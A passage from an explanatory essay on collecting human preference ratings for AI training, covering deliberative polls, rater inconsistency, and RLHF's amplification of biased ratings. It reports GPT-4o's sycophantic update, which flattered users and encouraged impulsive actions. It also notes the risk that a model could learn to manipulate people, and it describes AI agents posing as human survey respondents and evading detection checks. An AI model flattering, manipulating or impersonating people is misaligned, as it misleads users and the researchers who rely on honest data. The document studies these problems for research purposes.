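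Participants in all four countries turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
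| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Among American participants, the share opposed rose from 36% to 52%. But the American control group also turned against the idea, more than a third as much as the participants did. In Germany, the control group moved half as far as the participants, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The change among participants alone therefore overstates the event's effect.

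The largest gain for any proposal in Germany has a similar problem. Compared with the control group, Germans who deliberated moved 1.01 points towards having chatbots rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Slightly more than half of that difference came from the control group, whose support fell by 0.53 points. The two groups had started 0.70 points apart on this proposal, and they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated. Some of the apparent effect may therefore be two unusual starting averages moving back towards normal.

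The largest gain that did not depend mainly on the control group was in Spain. Support there for using past conversations, if users know about it and can delete their history, rose by 0.83 points, while the control group's support fell by 0.16.

Across all four countries, Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls, who had stayed at home, 144 times and found 30 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about seven at their threshold, so the event did change opinions. But most changes were too small to distinguish from those in the control group. The Stanford lab argues that an opinion that survives a weekend of counterarguments is also informative, and a developer might reasonably trust it more than a first reaction.

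Opinions shifted differently across countries. The share of Spanish participants who wanted human-like chatbots rose from 38% to 54%, while the share of German participants who did not want them rose from 37% to 45%. A one-sided briefing would probably have pushed both countries in the same direction, at least on this question.

Some participants arrived without an opinion. Before the event, 19% of Germans answered "don't know" when asked whether chatbots meant for amusement should prefer edgy answers to inoffensive ones. Afterwards 5% did, though the average score barely changed. Across all questions, the share of participants without an opinion fell from 9.2% to 5.9%, while in the control group it stayed at about 8%. Ordinary surveys also collect non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no settled opinion and choose something because they were asked. Secrecy can't make those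 answers more truthful, because these people have no preference to hide. Information and time to think give them a chance to form an opinion.

Participants also learned something about the subject. The share who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents false information as fact rose from 40% to 60% in Germany, from 34% to 50% in the United States, and from 25% to 33% in Brazil. Even after the briefing, half of the American participants couldn't correctly explain hallucination, one of the best-known problems with the technology they were making rules for.

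### Who came, and who paid

The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people to recruit 1,545 participants, or 9% of those interviewed. About 5,500 people expressed interest, and about 4,000 of them received an invitation. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues call them generalisable to each country's population. But weighting can't fully correct for the absence of people who dislike talking to strangers about politics or distrust Meta, just as it can't for raters who refuse to give their names.

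Meta's sponsorship is a separate worry, because participants felt better about AI after the event. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in every country. More participants had also tried a chatbot (71% of Americans, up from 60%), so some opinions may have changed because people used the technology rather than because they discussed it. Meta didn't necessarily cause the warmer attitudes. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a separate controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it.

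An outside committee vetted the 2023 briefing, but the sponsor still influences which questions people discuss. A group that spends its weekend discussing how a chatbot should personalise its answers has little time to ask whether companies should build such chatbots.

### What the companies did with the results

Before the 2023 forum, Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) said the company hoped participants' principles would help inform its systems. Six months after the forum, Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reported that its teams were reviewing the findings. By March 2026, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credited the forum with influencing what its chatbots remember, how they notify users about AI features, and a decision to give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks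 for a user) a more neutral default style.

Meta cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. Participants' support for this ranged from 67% to 78% across countries before the event and from 74% to 84% after it, so an ordinary survey would have given Meta much the same answer. The discussion increased opposition to using past conversations secretly and, especially in Spain and the United States, increased support for letting users delete their history.

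Participants were nearly as united on romance. In every country, at least 73% wanted chatbots trained to offer friendly companionship only. Meta's account of how it used the forum doesn't mention this finding. It describes changes to features and default settings, not training a model on the participants' judgements. Participants also judged general rules rather than comparing individual answers, so their opinions would be easier to use in a constitution than in a reward model.

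The next forum took place in October 2024, with 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports that another 1,033 people served as controls. Participants considered 19 proposals about AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted users to choose what an agent remembers, instead of having memory switched on by default. Participants were also less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making clear what they were doing. After the discussion, fewer people believed that AI would make people feel less lonely. In 2023, agreement with a similar statement had risen in all four countries, though only slightly in Brazil.

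Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these regions supports a vision of personalised AI, a conclusion that suits the company's plans. Participants did support it, but with conditions about transparency and control, which Meta also reports. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results and to support independent research on the data. The lab planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them how Meta had responded. Such calls make a company accountable to participants without revealing their individual answers to the final questionnaire.

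In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal sponsored a forum on what AI agents should be allowed to do. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. Two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing with academics from two Indian institutions. Participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but wary of giving them medical and financial ones, though they became more open to these if the agent needed the user's approval before finishing. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing from sources such as "location or language data" (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*).

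Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underlined the importance of areas the company already focused on. Meta said it hoped the forum would be a blueprint for further collaboration. Neither company named a decision that the forum had changed, though companies may need more than a few months to act on the results. Several sponsors make it harder for one company to slant the agenda towards its own product, but all six sponsors have an interest in people using AI agents.

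### When discussion pushes people further apart

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that when like-minded people talk, they usually end up with a more extreme version of what they already thought. Part of the reason is that they mostly hear arguments for the view they already hold. Suppose seven members of a ten-person panel favour a stricter chatbot, three favour a franker one, and each offers one argument for their view. Everyone hears seven arguments for strictness and three for frankness, so even a member who weighs them all fairly may become stricter. Members also care what the others think of them, and may take a slightly stronger position than their neighbours to show that they are on the group's side.

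"Polarization" in Sunstein's sense means that a group's average moves towards an extreme, whether or not its members move apart. Three people who start at 6, 7 and 8 and finish at 8, 8 and 9 have polarized, even though they agree more closely than before. Reviewers have had trouble summing up the evidence, partly because researchers use so many definitions. Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed eighty papers for *Deliberation and polarization* (2023) and, as Goyal and colleagues report, found a roughly even split between those in which polarization increased and those in which it decreased. A count like this gives a small study as much weight as a large one, but it does show that a developer can't assume discussion will bring raters together.

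Deliberative polls are designed to counter Sunstein's mechanism. Random groups are less likely to be one-sided, the briefing supplies arguments that a group might not have thought of, and confidential final answers give people less reason to show off. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues tested whether this works, using 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They looked for polarization in Sunstein's sense; homogenization, in which a group's members become more alike; and domination, in which a group moves towards the opinions of its more privileged members, such as men or people with more education. They found that none of the three was strong or routine.

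These results are reassuring about the format, although its inventor was one of the researchers. The results are weaker evidence about an individual group, because one group that follows a confident lawyer and another that reacts against one can cancel out in the average. They also don't apply to every conversation among raters. Annotators who discuss hard cases in a company chat channel have no balanced briefing, outside experts or random mixing of viewpoints, so they are closer to the groups Sunstein had in mind.

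### Persuasion or conformity

A change in a group's average or spread doesn't show why its members changed their minds. Four people who move towards the middle because they dislike standing out can produce the same final numbers as four people who listened to each other and reconsidered. Goyal and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by looking at where each member ends up.

Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 before a discussion. In one group, their ratings become 3, 4, 6 and 7 respectively, so the two extreme members move slightly inwards and their order stays the same. In another group, the same starting ratings become 6, 3, 7 and 4. The mean and spread match those of the first group, but the person who initially liked the proposal least now rates it higher than the person who initially liked it most.

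Kendall's rank correlation measures the difference. It takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the two are still in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four people form six pairs. In the first group all six keep their order, so τ is 6/6, or 1. In the second group three pairs keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0. If everyone moved up by two points, or halfway towards the average, τ would still be 1, so a low value shows that people's order has changed.

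The researchers applied this to two of Meta's polls: the 2023 poll on chatbots and a 2022 poll of 6,342 participants from 32 countries about bullying and harassment in virtual reality.

| Poll | Questions | Typical τ with discussion | Typical τ in control group | Questions on which discussion lowered τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, virtual reality | 71 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 (97%) |
| 2023, chatbots | 44 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 (93%) |

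Discussion had a very consistent but small effect, reversing the order of about two or three extra pairs in every 100. In the 2022 poll, about 38 of every 100 pairs reversed (τ = 0.248), compared with 35 in the control group. In 2023, the figures were 34 and 31.

The control group's figures may matter more to anyone who collects ratings. When people answered the same questions twice with no discussion in between, about a third of pairs of people still reversed their order. The coarse scale explains part of this, because two people who tie in only one of the surveys are counted roughly at random as keeping or reversing their order. Even so, many people evidently had no firm position on how virtual spaces or chatbots should work. A developer could check how consistent its own raters are by showing them some pairs of answers again a few weeks later.

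Discussion also had a less uniform effect on disagreement than repetition alone. In the 2022 control group, opinions became less varied on 69 of 71 questions. Among discussion participants, they became less varied on 43 and more varied on 28, so groups do not always pull their members towards the middle. A developer could use such results to find issues that still divide people after they have heard the arguments.

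### The arguments that moved people

To study what changes opinions within a group, Goyal and colleagues used a 2021 poll called Shaping Our Future, in which 617 people connected with 38 American colleges discussed political reform and climate policy. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o score 6,232 statements from the transcripts on how much each one supported the proposal being discussed, whether it gave a justification, and whether it added anything new.

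Group opinion moved towards the views expressed in discussion. Statements were scored for support from 0 (opposition) to 2 (agreement), and a group whose statements averaged half a point higher shifted about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on the 11-point opinion scale. Members who said nothing, 28% of the group on a typical topic, also shifted towards the view they heard, by about three quarters as much, so the effect was not only due to speakers announcing changes of mind they had already made.

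The link between expressed support and shifts in opinion was stronger when statements were better justified. At an average level of justification, one extra point of expressed support went with a shift of 1.6 points. When statements scored one point higher on a 1-to-5 scale of justification, the shift was about 2.1 points. Among silent members the shift rose more steeply, from 1.2 to 2.1 points. New ideas did not detectably strengthen the link.

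The researchers conclude that organisers should encourage people to give reasons. But their definition of a justification is narrower than giving reasons, because the model gave high scores to statements that included examples or anecdotes. A moving story about a cousin's experience could score higher than a careful general argument with no example. The finding may therefore show that vivid illustrations persuade people, which they do in good and bad arguments alike. This poll also had no control group, and participants who had read the briefing may already have been changing their minds before the discussion began.

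### What reshuffling cannot prove

Goyal and colleagues interpret the lower rank correlations as a sign that people really reconsidered. But conformity can also change people's rank order, because participants belonged to many different groups. For example, one person might start at 4 in a group of enthusiasts and another at 6 in a group of sceptics. If each simply follows the local majority, they might finish at 7 and 3. This swap lowers the correlation across the whole poll, even though neither person has weighed any arguments. The result for silent members fits this explanation as well as it fits persuasion.

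Carelessness would also lower the correlation, because people who are tired after a weekend of meetings and click at random would shift position relative to everyone else. The fall in "don't know" answers suggests that participants felt surer of their opinions by the end, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Even sincere reconsideration isn't always an improvement, since a good speaker can talk people into a mistake.

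An organiser could get better evidence by assigning people with the same starting opinion to groups with different majorities, and giving some groups the arguments without revealing how many members support each side. If people followed the majority only when they could see it, that would suggest conformity. If they moved just as much without knowing the numbers, the arguments would be the more likely cause. The Habermas Machine, which shows participants a group statement instead of each other's opinions, could be adapted for this test.

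### Discussing the question with an AI model

Hewitt and colleagues ran an experiment without a group. They asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on some of the 65 proposals from the deliberative polls, then had each person chat with one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, people gave their opinions again.

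On average, the chats moved opinions in directions similar to those of the deliberative polls. This similarity held for the questions about American politics and the questions about chatbots from Meta's 2023 forum, but it disappeared among people who had talked about travel. Nobody in these chats had a majority of fellow participants to follow, so the result suggests that information and arguments account for at least part of the average shifts in deliberative polls, unless the models influenced people in some other way that happened to produce similar shifts.

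The standard deviation of opinion fell by about 0.13 in the original polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, though the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, which a stranger with opposing views is less likely to do, but they did not test this. Meeting opponents may be what brings the parties closer together, but the experiment can't show whether this happens through understanding or a wish to get along.

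All six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others. If a developer wants an AI to brief its raters or mediate between them, using models from several companies protects against one company's quirks but offers little protection if the models share a slant.

Hewitt and colleagues propose the deliberative polls as a benchmark for judging whether an AI's influence on its users is healthy. They acknowledge that somebody has to choose what goes into a briefing, that the data came only from Americans, and that old polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. They also advise against training a model to score well on it, because the model could learn to push people in the approved direction by manipulating them. A model that gave people better information than the original briefing might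 also correctly move them the other way.

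## Consequences for training on preference ratings

The cases for private and for public feedback both depend on the assumption that raters already have preferences, which an audience then distorts or improves. The deliberative polls give some reason to doubt this, since many people in the control groups gave noticeably different answers when asked the same questions again. If raters' answers are similarly unstable, a developer could protect their privacy perfectly and still train its model on answers that mean very little.

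### Whether raters have preferences to conceal

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort ratings into four types and look for them in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a rater's scores for identical replies on different occasions differed by at least 15 points.

| Type of rating | Where it comes from | Example of conflicting scores | Cases |
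|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | 4 |
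| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater has a real view that is still forming | 63 and 85 for agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 1 |

The researchers selected cases in which the scores disagreed, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes applies to inconsistent ratings, not to all ratings. They also had to infer each rater's state of mind from the scores and the content. A score of 10 for a polite greeting could come from boredom or a slip of the mouse, though Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks.

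They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how much harm a helpful answer to a request would do. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

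The broader reported inconsistency rates, 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, are less informative. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved the same reply, and a rater may reasonably score different replies differently. Likewise, four of the seven PluriHarms pairs matched a milder request with a more harmful one.

Both datasets record scores, while preference-based training usually relies on choices between two answers. A rater who uses the scale erratically might still prefer one answer to another every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about judgements about values, where the options are less familiar and the criteria less clear.

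To test whether unstable ratings affect a developer's conclusions, they measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's scores. They then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority view on whether each prompt was harmful. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when drawn only from the less consistent half.

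A flipped label isn't necessarily more accurate. The more consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average, so a developer that kept only those raters would also get a stricter model, which might refuse reasonable requests more often. The consistency measure also has a weakness, because a rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme will have more varied scores than one who condemns them all. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

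They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting people with different traits. The developer instead has to show raters some of the same material twice, which requires a lasting identifier for each rater but not a name.

### What privacy and discussion can repair

Privacy can't help a rater who has no preference to hide. A "no preference" button would help more, since survey researchers have found that answers change a great deal when people can say "I don't know". Privacy may still matter when raters construct a preference on the spot, because they will use whatever comes to mind, and if colleagues are watching, that may be the colleagues' approval.

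Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that deliberation may help people settle preferences that are genuine but still forming, the rarest type in their 44 cases. They recommend asking the question more carefully when preferences are constructed, and repairing the task when they are artifacts. Discussion could plausibly help with some of these cases too. Raters who talked about the reply on Kanye West might notice that it was both balanced and evasive, and then decide which mattered more to them. In Meta's 2023 poll, fewer participants lacked an opinion at the end than at the start. But discussion won't give people a meaningful preference between two polite greetings.

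People who answer more firmly after a discussion may have adopted the group's view rather than formed their own. A developer could check by asking the same people again some weeks later, in different words and without the group. If the discussion helped them form a real preference, most should answer the same way.

Some evidence from AI raters suggests that discussion improves private ratings. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI models privately rated research papers, discussed them in groups of three and then privately rated them again. The second ratings were more accurate. However, the researchers could score those ratings against a known outcome, which isn't possible when people disagree about how frank a chatbot should be.

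Discussion is too slow for tens of thousands of comparisons, most of which don't need it. A developer could reserve it for contested value questions where raters keep changing their answers.

### How misreporting reaches the assistant

Where raters do have preferences, the harm from misreporting depends on how evenly they are split. Suppose 45% privately prefer answer A to answer B, but 55% choose A when others can see their choice. Braghieri's campus experiment implies a shift of about this size, 10 points, for an evenly split question. A reward model that fits the recorded choices exactly would score A 0.20 above B, when the raters' private preferences would put it 0.20 below.

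The last stage of training enlarges that difference. The developer pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of this process, which gives the odds of one answer over another:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\lambda}\right)$$

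Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives an answer, π is the probability after training, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, honest ratings divide the odds of A over B by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, while the public ratings multiply them by the same factor. An assistant that started equally likely to give either answer would choose A 12% of the time after honest ratings and 88% after public ones.

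If 80% privately prefer A and 90% choose it publicly, the audience increases A's lead from 1.39 to 2.20 but doesn't change the order, because A was already ahead. The table shows how often the trained assistant would choose A over B in each case if it again starts from equal odds.

| Penalty (λ) | 45% choose A | 55% choose A | 80% choose A | 90% choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 80% | 90% |
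| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With a penalty of 1, the assistant reproduces the split among raters. With a weaker penalty, it usually follows even a narrow majority, and it behaves almost the same whether the majority is 80% or 90%. That difference still matters to a developer that also wants to serve the minority, because the public ratings make the minority look half its actual size.

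A 10-point push towards A reverses the order only if A's private support is between 40% and 50%. Privacy is therefore most valuable where opinion is closely divided and people care what others think of their answer, as they might with political slant or explicit fiction. A developer can find such cases by first collecting a small number of private ratings.

The formula describes an ideal case. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, and developers may stop training before the assistant reaches the predicted odds. Reward models can also exaggerate narrow majorities. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two answers in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when training included every annotator's choice. If so, a false majority of 55% could have nearly as much influence as a real consensus.

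Random mistakes do much less damage than a shared bias, since they shrink the better response's lead without reversing it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that reward models trained on single ratings, including conflicting ones, still performed well on test pairs where several reviewers agreed. That result is encouraging about noise, but it is weak evidence about shared bias, because a modest bias is least likely to change the order of pairs on which reviewers agree.

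### Biases that private raters share

Working conditions could push raters in the same direction even when nobody sees their answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on their choices might then reassure people in distress for too long before suggesting any help.

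In one of their illustrations, 20% of ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. This raises the comforting answer's overall share from 50% to 53%, which gives it a lead of 0.12. With a penalty of 0.1, even that small lead would multiply its odds by about 3.3.

Hiring more people in the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it may not add much information. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey sampling divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the size of the three-point shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure precisely.

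All these numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the idea on preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, some of whom may also rate chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study but not run it. They would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open AI model, and check whether early, prolonged validation became more common on prompts about distress.

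The pilot would test their way of measuring the pattern, but it would not show what causes it. The three versions differ in their training data as well as their training methods, and a company may also make its model warm on purpose. To test the cause, researchers would need either records of what individual raters saw and chose over time, which only companies hold, or an experiment that changed raters' working conditions.

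Developers often test a reward model against ratings they held back from training. If the same strained workforce supplied both sets of ratings, this test could miss the bias, and the model would seem accurate. A developer could compare raters from several companies and check whether their choices change after a run of distressing prompts.

Knowing that an AI will learn from their choices can also change how people behave. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that the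 training had ended.

A developer that wanted to know how people normally bargain would consider this bias, but one that asks raters what a model ought to do might welcome it, because it resembles the public spirit Mill expected from open voting. Telling raters what their answers are for is much safer than publishing their names.

### Flattery from private clicks

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. This is the best-known failure of user feedback, and it did not involve people hiding their preferences. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

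OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so this reward probably amplified the problem.

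An invented example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the developer gives the thumbs signal half the weight of the main one, the frank answer still leads by 0.05 points. At 70% of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 points, and training starts to favor it.

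Users did not have to lie for this to happen. Many people sincerely enjoy hearing that they are right, and a click records that enjoyment before they find out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Making the clicks public would not have solved that problem, and it would have discouraged people asking about private troubles. Asking users a week later whether the advice had helped would have been more useful.

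Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off. The company relied on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The testers knew OpenAI's written standards and could discuss their doubts with colleagues, so the episode gives some support to reasoned, accountable judgement. The support is limited because the testers worried about tone and style and had not explicitly identified flattery as the problem.

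### Manipulated votes and AI-written ratings

People who can vote without proving who they are can try to rig the result. Public sites that rank chatbots typically show visitors two answers from unnamed models and ask which is better. Hiding the models' names keeps reputation from influencing the vote, but a visitor who recognises a model's style can still favour it every time. A higher ranking could bring a company more customers, so the company has a motive to do this on a large scale.

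False votes would skew training data in the same way. If 1,000 honest votes split evenly between two kinds of answer and someone adds 50 false ones, the favoured kind leads by 0.10 in log-odds. With a penalty of 0.1, training would multiply its odds by 2.6. A developer can defend against this by verifying that each voter is a different person and limiting the weight of each account.

AI has made verification harder. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI program that took surveys while posing as a person. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks and kept its answers consistent with an invented age, income and education. The paper also shows that someone could instruct such a program to shift a poll's results. Passing the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people is therefore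 no longer good evidence that a person is answering.

However, it is easier for a fake respondent to complete one survey than to remain on a well-run panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms such as Prolific keep a lasting identity for each respondent and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. A fake respondent would have to build up a credible history without being detected. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it, but their argument is consistent with the earlier evidence for lasting pseudonyms.

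Estimates of how many respondents are really AI programs vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged as AI fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the tool.

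Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more open test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their survey to 211 people in person to measure how often real people failed the AI checks, and found that only 2.4% did. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of the online failures may have come from real people who pasted text or looked up answers.

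These apparent AI responses also changed the results. Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and those who failed the checks were much more approving than those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, including their answers raised the average rating from 1.22 to 2.33.

The checks caught every AI program that worked without human help and whose designer didn't know about the checks. A designer who did know about them built a program that escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. That loss would deter someone who wants to make money from surveys, but not a government or company willing to pay to influence a model.

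For now, ordinary raters trying to save time may be a more common problem than malicious ones. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes participants who mean no harm but send an AI program to earn a few dollars for them. If a rater did this, the developer would be paying for human preferences but getting an AI's.

Asking raters for written reasons makes using AI more tempting. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question. They may not all have been using AI, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their checks may miss people who use it only to improve their own answers. A developer that wants to know why raters chose an answer could ask some of them in a short conversation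 instead of requiring a written explanation after every choice.

AI-written ratings can also introduce biases that many raters share. *Two Wrongs, No Right* describes some AI annotators that rarely label anything hateful and others that apply the label too readily. It also describes a tendency to treat strong political statements as neutral. If hundreds of raters use the same chatbot, one model's biases will look like broad agreement among separate accounts.

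### Checking raters without telling them what to prefer

Developers need a way to reward careful work, but comparing raters with an expert risks punishing honest disagreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose comparing each rater with themselves and basing part of their pay on how consistent they are. This makes raters accountable to their employer without requiring them to guess what the employer thinks.

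A rater who flips a coin will repeat an earlier choice half the time. A rater who has settled preferences but pays attention to only 80% of the tasks will repeat one 82% of the time, because both choices are careful 64% of the time and half of the remaining 36% match by luck. With enough repeated pairs, a developer can tell these two raters apart without deciding which answer is right.

In Liu and colleagues' model of paying for consistency, a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal result faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall from the ideal to about a quarter with the rising bonus, but only to a little under half with the threshold bonus.

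Consistency is easy to fake, though. A rater can pass the test by always choosing the longer answer or the socially approved one, and an AI program may be more consistent than any person. A rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative" will also pass, although written criteria like those OpenAI's CoVal project collects could reveal the misunderstanding. The test therefore works best alongside identity checks, private answers and occasional questions about a rater's reasoning. It should also let raters change their minds after a discussion without losing pay.

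### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have compared the behavior of otherwise identical models trained on anonymous ratings and on named or deliberated ratings. Claims about which method produces a better assistant therefore rest on evidence about people's answers and on calculations like those above.

The closest study is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged chatbot answers on gender-related subjects for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven AI models on ratings from different groups, using different scales and ways of handling disagreement.

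Training on every rater's scores reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a two-point one. Models also behaved differently depending on whether their ratings came from women or men, or from liberals or conservatives. So if publicity or discussion changed raters' answers, the model would plausibly change too. But Ali and colleagues didn't vary publicity or discussion, and they told all participants that the ratings would help train future models.

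A direct test would randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs of answers privately, under their own names, or privately after a discussion. Researchers would train a copy of the same starting model on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings and the same penalty. A fourth group could read the briefing without discussing it, to separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion. The researchers should report how many people in each group refused to take part, because a model trained on the named ratings would reflect the views of those willing to be named.

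The researchers would also have to decide who judges the finished models. Private judges might favour the model trained on private ratings, and judges who had taken part in a discussion might favour the one trained after discussion. All three kinds of judge should therefore evaluate each model, and the researchers should also run factual tests that don't depend on anyone's preferences. They could also ask ordinary users some weeks later whether they still thought the advice had been good, which would help detect a model that had only learned to please them.

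## Consequences for training on written principles

A rating usually comes from one person, but several people shape a written principle. Somebody proposes it, others may vote on it, an editor rewords it, and a company decides whether to train a model on it. People can be anonymous at one stage and accountable at another. Anthropic and OpenAI have divided this work differently.

| Stage | Collective Constitutional AI (2023–24) | OpenAI's survey (2025) | Claude's constitution (2026) |
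|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Members of the public under random IDs, plus examples from researchers | Staff and an AI model, using unnamed participants' rankings and reasons | Named authors, with unnamed contributors and reviewers |
| Voting | The same members of the public | No vote on the proposed rules | No public vote |
| Editing | Researchers who signed the paper | Researchers who signed the announcement | Named authors |
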